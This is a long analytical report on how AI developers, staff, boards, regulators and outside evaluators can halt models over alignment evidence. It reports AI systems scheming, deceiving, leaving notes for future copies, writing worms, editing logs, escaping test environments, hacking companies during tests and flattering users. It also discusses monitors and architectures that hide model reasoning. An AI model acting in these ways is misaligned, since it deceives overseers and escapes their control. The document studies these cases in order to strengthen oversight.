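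Further evidence came in late July from the UK's AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%). Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. These results may have influenced the pauses. No report describes Anthropic withdrawing Mythos 5 in response to the results, and in November the company supplied the model's successor to vetted organisations.

### The early version of Claude Opus 4

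In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often when deception would help it reach its goal. Apollo, which OpenAI later engaged to look for subversion in its own models, had tested that version before the model's release. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card.

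In some tests the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts probably would not have worked in practice. Anthropic had seen similar problems in the same version, including a readiness to follow harmful instructions. It trained the model further and concluded the final version behaved much better.

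Anthropic released that final version in May 2025 with extra protections, but it added them because of a different finding. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the company's AI Safety Level 3, because evaluators thought it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic's policy required a defined set of safeguards for that capability finding, whereas the company responded to the alignment finding with more training and judged for itself whether the training had worked.

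Anthropic never released the version that Apollo had warned about, but that is weak evidence that Apollo's findings were decisive. Developers routinely replace early versions, and this one needed more training anyway, so Anthropic gave up little by following the advice. It would have been a much better test of the company if Apollo had reached the same conclusion about the final version a week before the launch.

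### The models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic has delayed releases several times for reasons other than alignment evidence, and in two early cases Amodei is known to have made the decision. In the summer of 2022, he chose not to release the first version of Claude and continued testing it, partly because he feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* quotes him as later saying, "I suspect it was the right thing to do", though he added that it was not clear-cut.

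The best account of a warning from Anthropic's safety staff reaching the company's leadership concerns the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Shortly before the launch, members of the safety team told Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. He was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round and competitors were preparing their own releases, but he ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that Amodei found the delay "painful".

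In that case, Amodei accepted a warning at an inconvenient time, before his staff had proved it. That is encouraging for anyone at Anthropic with evidence of misalignment. Their concern would be harder to resolve, though, because a week of tests can show more convincingly that a model is too weak to help with a weapon than that it is honest.

Anthropic delayed Claude Mythos Preview for much longer. It kept the model from the public in April 2026 because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Unauthorised users got into the restricted version on the day Anthropic announced it.

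Anthropic's stated reason for the halt was what Mythos Preview could do, although Freedom Bunker's claim that the model "went rogue in testing" makes this look like an alignment case. A completely obedient Mythos would have been at least as useful to a criminal, and probably more useful. The same evidence could have supported a halt for either reason, but the company chose the one already established in its policy and familiar to its customers.

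On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. The Next Web reports that Anthropic then "watched the White House shut it all down". Whatever the White House's reasons, the suspension does not show how Anthropic treats evidence about its own models, because Anthropic had already decided that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. By November, Anthropic was releasing a later version, Fable 5.2.

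### Meta and Google

ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had attributed a delay in launching a Muse model to safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down together, and it supported his argument by showing that a company could restrain itself.

A month earlier, Meta had disclosed that Muse hacked another company during cybersecurity testing. KTVU reports that Meta blamed Irregular, the firm running the test, for a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. The delay may have been a response to this incident, but "safety and security" could equally refer to misuse by customers or theft of the model. Meta has not published an alignment result that caused the delay, said what would end it or named who made the decision.

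There is even less evidence that Google has halted work over alignment findings. It shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026, but there is no documented link between that decision and safety, and companies sometimes shelve models because they perform poorly or a better one is nearly ready. Google did restrict access to Gemini 4 Argon over safety concerns at the end of September, but it did not publish an alignment finding as the cause. From mid-October it released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, the last on 18 November, so it was not visibly slowing down when Anthropic announced its delay.

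Google had evidence that could have justified a halt. In May 2026, Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its cybersecurity abilities. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. If Google stopped any work in May because of the break-ins, outsiders would not have known why until September.

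## What happens when staff or directors object and leadership disagrees?

Leadership has usually got its way in the disputes that have become public. Most of them happened at OpenAI, whose former staff and directors have spoken more openly than those at other companies. None was a clear case of someone presenting evidence of misalignment, asking for a halt and being refused, but they do show what can happen after someone objects. The most dramatic one began with people who had full authority to decide.

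### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four of the six directors supported the decision, including Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. A nonprofit controlled the business at the time, so the directors did not answer to shareholders, and they had the authority to dismiss him. Within five days Altman was back in his job, and three of the four directors who had supported his dismissal were leaving the board.

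The staff defeated the directors who had removed Altman. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that 95% of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Sutskever, one of those directors, also signed. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire anyone who left, which made the employees' threat to leave credible. The directors could have kept control of OpenAI, but hardly anyone would have stayed to work there.

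The 95% signature rate probably overstates how many employees thought the board was wrong. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Once most of their colleagues had signed, even someone who agreed with the directors risked being left at an empty company with worthless shares. The directors also gave potential supporters little evidence. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but offered no examples.

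In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than the boss. OpenAI's employees instead had it because they could leave together and the company could not operate without them.

This matters for a halt because a board's last resort, if the chief executive ignores its instructions, is to dismiss him, and everyone at OpenAI now knows that Sam Altman's dismissal was reversed. Staff might accept a delay to one model much more readily than the loss of a popular boss, though, and some might welcome the delay. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories of a 2026 petition to slow frontier development. But the petition called for the US government to act, and those who signed it may not want their own employer to slow down alone.

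### Why the crisis was not about alignment evidence

The board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty. According to Transformer, directors believed he had misled them, most notably by giving one of them the false impression that Tasha McCauley wanted another director, Helen Toner, removed. Sutskever reportedly compiled 20 examples of Altman misleading executives. These allegations concern Altman's treatment of his colleagues, not the behaviour of any model.

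Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for a couple of days, said he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job and found no specific disagreement about safety among them. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated and, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially, which makes the result somewhat less reassuring.

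In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner tied the dismissal more closely to safety, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman replied that he disagreed very significantly with her recollection, and Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, pointed to WilmerHale's findings. If Toner is right, the directors dismissed Altman partly because they doubted that they would hear about problems with a model, not because of anything a model had done.

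### The GPT-4 test in India

One of the safety processes required a joint Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the allegation in The New York Times in June 2024, based on what others had told him. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company acknowledged that some of the tests had mixed in results from an early version, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. The lack of approval is therefore fairly well established.

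Kokotajlo's other claim is harder to check. He said the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. After Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, the chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to a journalist, and Microsoft sharply limited the length of conversations within a couple of weeks. If the safety board did have the Indian reports, it had an early warning of misaligned behaviour in a real product and let the launch go ahead.

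OpenAI's directors also heard about the test by accident. According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman biographer, an employee told one of them about it in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. She also reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but that the paperwork Toner asked for covered only one.

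In India, nobody asked the Deployment Safety Board for approval, so nobody had to overrule it. A rule that a committee must approve a launch works only if the people able to launch know about the rule and follow it. OpenAI's later Control Room system for research jobs is stronger in this respect, because an engineer in a hurry can more easily forget to consult a committee than run a model on hardware that blocks it.

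### The testers who thought GPT-4o seemed off

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the behaviour of a planned update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, felt slightly off. The warning reached the people deciding on the release, but OpenAI released the update anyway, finishing on 25 April.

The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had not intended this, so it was misalignment, though milder than hiding an unauthorised action. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. They began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

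On 2 May, OpenAI published an unusually frank review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The automated tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Because nobody had a test for sycophancy, the company had to weigh these results against a few people's unease. In the review, OpenAI described its decision to go with the results as "the wrong call".

The numbers were incomplete, and sycophancy could also improve them. Suppose users ask for an opinion on a bad business plan. A candid reply might get a thumbs-up from 55% of them and a flattering one from 70%. A trial that measures approval would record the flattery as a 15-point improvement. Training had the same problem. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had weakened the reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

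The testers expressed a doubt about the model's tone, and OpenAI's review does not describe any of them asking for the release to stop, so it would be unfair to say that executives ignored a recommendation to halt. A company that held back every model that struck someone as slightly off would release very few.

OpenAI still changed its rules about what can block a launch. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (confidently making things up) as possible reasons to block one. It would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if user trials looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and to run an early trial in which users could volunteer to try a model and report problems.

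This is the most direct promise OpenAI has made about weak alignment evidence, and a good one, since people may now act on a tester's unease before she has quantified it. The review did not give testers a veto or say who would do the blocking. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later fits the promise well, because the model's faults included misreporting its own work. But leadership seems to have agreed with the evidence by then, so the promise has not yet been tested in a case where leadership disagrees.

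### Three dismissals

The most serious recent dispute concerns staff who wanted OpenAI to be more careful about losing the ability to read its models' reasoning. The company dismissed three of them around the end of September 2026: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's safety case programme.

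Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what led up to this. The three say they raised concerns inside OpenAI over the summer about possible new designs for models that would write down fewer of their intermediate steps. In August, Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to pursue designs that hide this reasoning from people. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access for its investigation. The vice-president in charge of safety research wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry.

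On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked to look at their personal phones. They found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help read the logs of the attack. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings and dismissed them.

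The researchers say they received no written explanation. They have described what they learned in person:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He had authorisation, and removed sensitive details before sharing his proposal |
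| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message within minutes |

All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies passing any to The Information.

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. They said the investigation had also found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, but did not describe the breach. They also said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the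 dismissals. She said Wang's access to the email account was not in itself the problem.

### Was it retaliation?

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the researchers after an internal investigation, and that their contact with outsiders was part of the reason in at least Korbak's case. They disagree about the motive. Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about monitorability. He knows the company well, but this is an inference, since he was not present when OpenAI made the decision.

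The timing and the lack of specific reasons support him. So does the choice of people, because it would be a coincidence for one leak inquiry to remove three of the staff most closely involved in outside scrutiny and still miss the leaker. But hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the petition for a slowdown, and there is no sign that the company has retaliated against them. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs. Anthropic, which invited METR in on generous terms in October, likewise told its staff not to share model architectures with METR, because those details are especially likely to leak.

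The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI may have found something serious about former employees that it cannot properly disclose, but it would have issued much the same statement if it had found nothing serious.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, given OpenAI's record. The closest precedent is from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner later said that a major reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to the board about weak security, and that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comments. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his concerns. The two cases are similar enough that a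 cautious employee might conclude that asking an outsider for a second opinion is dangerous, whatever OpenAI's motives were.

### The letter and the response

On 8 October, Korbak and the other researchers published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, which they described as another body overseeing safety. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back. They also wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

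The second request is close to a demand for a halt. The letter argues that developers "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability" as long as they rely on monitoring for safety. If OpenAI accepted this as a rule, it would have to abandon some designs no matter how well they performed.

OpenAI replied that it "strongly agreed" with the recommendations, according to a staff memo quoted by Mowshowitz. Its public statement was a little more careful, because the industry-wide commitment it endorsed leaves open what the company would do if its rivals refused. The reply came from the research leaders, and none of the three bodies the letter was addressed to has publicly answered it, although the researchers presumably wrote to them because they wanted someone outside management to look into the matter.

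The company has since done part of what the letter asked. Two weeks later it disclosed its pilot with METR and Redwood Research, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The company also engaged Apollo Research in November. But the 9 October statement did not explain which messages to an outside evaluator could get an employee dismissed, and Mowshowitz called clear rules on this a key early test of the company's sincerity.

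Koch (2026), who helps people in the industry blow the whistle, argues more broadly in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves. This seems right even if OpenAI's account is accurate. If a company can dismiss the people who brief its outside auditors, on evidence that only it has seen, the auditors depend on the company's goodwill for their information.

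Five weeks after the letter, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped their test environment. If staff missed the signs, OpenAI was bad at gathering evidence, but if someone reported them and work continued, there was an objection that nobody outside the company has heard about. The allegation is unproven. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major developer had found (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

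### Leaving in protest

Many people who lose an argument inside an AI company resign. Transformer counted eight safety-minded employees who had left OpenAI by May 2024. The most senior, Sutskever and Jan Leike, had jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities. OpenAI closed the team the week the two left and moved its work into other groups.

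Those resignations embarrassed OpenAI, but they are not known to have stopped a model. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 may have achieved more. He left days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, and publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Within about a week, Amodei and Altman had both endorsed the idea of pacing frontier development. They may already have been moving toward that position, since staff across the industry had been petitioning for it all summer.

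Resigning is also a poor way to stop a particular model. The person who leaves loses access to the evidence and is usually still bound by confidentiality. If Lena resigned over the coding agent that edited its logs, she could warn the public about AI agents in general, but she probably couldn't publish the 31 edits.

### Internal reporting channels

Lena could file a report instead. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets staff report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report. The options include the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), at least one executive who does not report to the RSO and, for complaints about the RSO, a director.

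Anthropic then has to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and keep a record. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including unfounded ones, and must be told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect people who make reports from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in 2024 shows why the last promise matters, as he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company after leaving.

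The procedure is well designed, but it covers only breaches of the policy, which forbids much less than it used to. In 2025, a researcher could have reported that Anthropic was training a dangerous model without the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, she could report that a Risk Report was late or that nobody had sent the directors the internal criticism. If the chief executive and the RSO have read her evidence of misalignment and decided to carry on, they have followed the policy, so she has no breach to report.

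OpenAI's equivalent is its Raising Concerns Policy. Staff can use it to report that the company has broken a rule in the Preparedness Framework or is following one badly, and OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct any problems it confirms. The framework doesn't guarantee that a director will receive the report, which matters if the complaint is about Altman. It also doesn't require OpenAI to pause the disputed work during the investigation.

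### What California protects

Since January 2026, staff in California have also had some legal protection. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, bars developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk posed by the developer's work, or a violation of the act. Covered employees are those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk here means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

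Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. With those amendments, the act probably covers Lena, who is an alignment tester, but not the 400 engineers at her company who use the agent all day. One of those engineers might well be the first to notice that the agent had edited a log in real work. Even Lena may not be able to claim a specific danger of catastrophe based on 31 edits in 1,000 test runs.

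The act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It does not mention journalists or outside evaluators. Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify, but his Signal messages to Greenblatt probably would not.

If a covered employee sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions (Mondaq, *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). A court can order the company to pay her legal fees, and an order to undo the retaliation stays in force while the company appeals. Such a lawsuit would make a company such as OpenAI state in court the reasons it has declined to give publicly. But the company might well cite a breach of its confidentiality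 rules as an independent reason.

Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for these reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. Lena would at least know whether anyone was looking into her finding. The court can protect her job, and the attorney general can investigate the company, but the executives who already have her report still decide whether to turn off the agent.

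No report made through these channels is publicly known to have stopped training, internal deployment or a release. Most such reports are confidential, so a successful one might never become public. In the best-documented case of a staff warning delaying a model, that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety team went directly to Amodei instead of using the formal channels.

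## Can law or outside evaluators force a halt?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to halt the release of a general-purpose AI model by restricting its access to the EU market or ordering its withdrawal. No European or American law on frontier AI gives anyone outside a developer similar power over training or internal deployment, and no outside evaluator can block anything. A court might be able to force a halt, since California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face asks for an injunction, but the state filed it four months after the attack.

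Most outside rules work less directly, by requiring a company to write down its procedures, give particular people responsibility for risk, or let somebody check the work. Any of these can help an employee who wants a model stopped, but the company still decides whether to stop it.

### Europe's power over the market

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with heavier duties if the models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The Commission can demand access to such a model and evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

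The Commission can force a halt, but only in the European market. A developer could comply by cutting off its European customers and continuing elsewhere. The Act also largely exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not have helped Lena, the invented tester, whose company had never sold the coding agent that was editing its logs.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more of a model's life. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and loss of control is one of the risks they must always assess. This commitment formally covers training, but each company writes and applies its own criteria for "acceptable".

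The code is more specific about who should do what. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another senior manager, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. Auditors check whether the whole system works, and a board committee oversees it. In the code's model arrangement, the manager who monitors the risks does not also run research or product development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, would not fit that description if he did this monitoring as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). But the code allows other arrangements, so this would not necessarily be a breach.

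### What the American states require

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using one extensively in-house. It must also address the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The law does not require anyone's approval for a training run. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation but has no power under the act to switch off a model.

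The duty to follow a published framework could have given legal force to a promise to halt, but developers have separated the documents they write for regulators from their main safety policies. OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. A company that broke a promise found only in its main policy might not have broken the law.

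SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and one type of incident is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lena's 31 log edits in 1,000 test runs would not count. The same edits in real work might count, but the company would only have to report them and could leave the agent running.

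New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Although it would have covered only releases, it was the closest either state came to a legal duty to stop.

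Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. These audits can cover training or internal use only to the extent that the commitments being checked do, and auditors normally review what a company has already done. A developer that expects an audit may keep better records and think harder before ignoring its own procedures, but the auditor can't suspend a model while the evidence is in dispute.

### The White House Accord

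The federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for officials to examine frontier models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules, which the government did not publish. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily tell what would happen if officials objected to a model.

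On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everybody's reports.

The accord's first layer is surprisingly relevant to misalignment. Each company agrees to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). "Deployment" could include internal use, although the text does not say so.

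The accord requires the board committee to ensure that the company fixes any problems. A determined committee could treat that as a reason to demand a halt, but the accord does not give it the right to order one. OpenAI already has such a committee, with more power than the accord requires, and Anthropic has a safety and risk committee. Google's AGI Futures Council would be a poor fit because it includes senior managers as well as directors.

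Nobody enforces the steps in the accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. The signatories conceded that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

The government may have more informal power than these documents suggest. Claude Fable 5 was suspended in June after the White House intervened, even though no frontier AI statute gave officials a veto. But such pressure depends on what officials know and care about, and they are much more likely to hear about a famous product than about an internal coding agent.

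### Evaluators inside the building

Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six people from METR had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

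METR publishes its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require certain kinds of redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the redacted material. These terms give METR much more freedom than Anthropic and OpenAI at first wanted reviewers to have. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets.

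Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier see less, carry out narrow investigations, and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier.

Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. The lack of access to architecture could matter a lot. The researchers OpenAI dismissed were worried about architectures that leave less of a model's reasoning readable. METR might notice that a new Claude was harder to monitor, but only after Anthropic had trained it.

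Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replied that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The bigger difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop. METR's staff can tell Anthropic's executives, and later the public, that an agent is dangerous, but they have no right to turn it off.

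OpenAI's closest known equivalent is its engagement of Apollo Research, which also has no known power to halt work. Both companies chose their own evaluators, which critics regard as a threat to independence.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models gives some idea of what deep access can produce. The study was a separate project that began before the embedded evaluators arrived. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. It published the results on 5 November.

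Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one index, its version of an index by the research group Epoch. METR compared how quickly Anthropic's index rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Allowing for more kinds of uncertainty, METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

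Access to unreleased models made a difference. Anthropic's published estimate, which did not include the newest models, was 1.7. METR gave little weight to some of the more dramatic evidence, such as informal Slack polls in which staff thought the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. It also acknowledged that the index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, it said.

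Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that details of the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable justification, but a company would also give it if the details were merely embarrassing. METR takes donations rather than fees, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An evaluator that depends on such access risks losing it if it offends the developers.

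The study measured capability rather than alignment, but it bears on who has authority over both. A doubling of the normal rate of progress can put Anthropic over its threshold for automated AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the result required a judgment, which the policy left to Anthropic. Five days after the study appeared, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. It had planned its own analysis anyway, so METR may not have changed the answer, but announcing the opposite would have been awkward.

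### External review of Risk Reports

Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that the company has concluded is over that threshold and the public version omits information a reasonable safety researcher would need. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow. The November finding rested on models that Anthropic had yet to build, so it is unclear whether the duty had begun to apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time.

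The terms are good once a review happens. Reviewers must know the field well, including how a model might fake good behaviour in a test. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. They see almost everything and publish their view of the reasoning, evidence and redactions.

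But the review comes after the chief executive and the RSO have made their decision. Once the report has gone to the board and the trust, Anthropic has a week to share it with the reviewers and asks them to comment within 30 days. The public might therefore hear of a serious objection 37 days after the board got the report. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and trust look at the report, which would help. A separate yearly third-party review checks only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

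Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. In its original review, published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though it did not find that the risk was high. The policy did not specify any consequence for such a conclusion, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a month later. METR's conclusion would have been enough to stop work under a rule that required a convincing argument that the risk was low before work could continue.

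### A third line of defence

Outside reviewers will always be involved late and only briefly. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has proposed a more permanent arrangement, borrowed from banks and other large companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) divides responsibility for risk among three groups. The first line is the people who build and sell the models, who must manage the risks they create. The second is specialists in risk, compliance and safety, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board instead of to the executives. The EU's code divides the work in much the same way.

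In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), Schuett argues that an internal audit team could find practices that look good on paper but don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the company, and give worried employees somewhere to raise concerns. He also acknowledges drawbacks, including that a weak audit could create false confidence and that few auditors know enough about frontier models.

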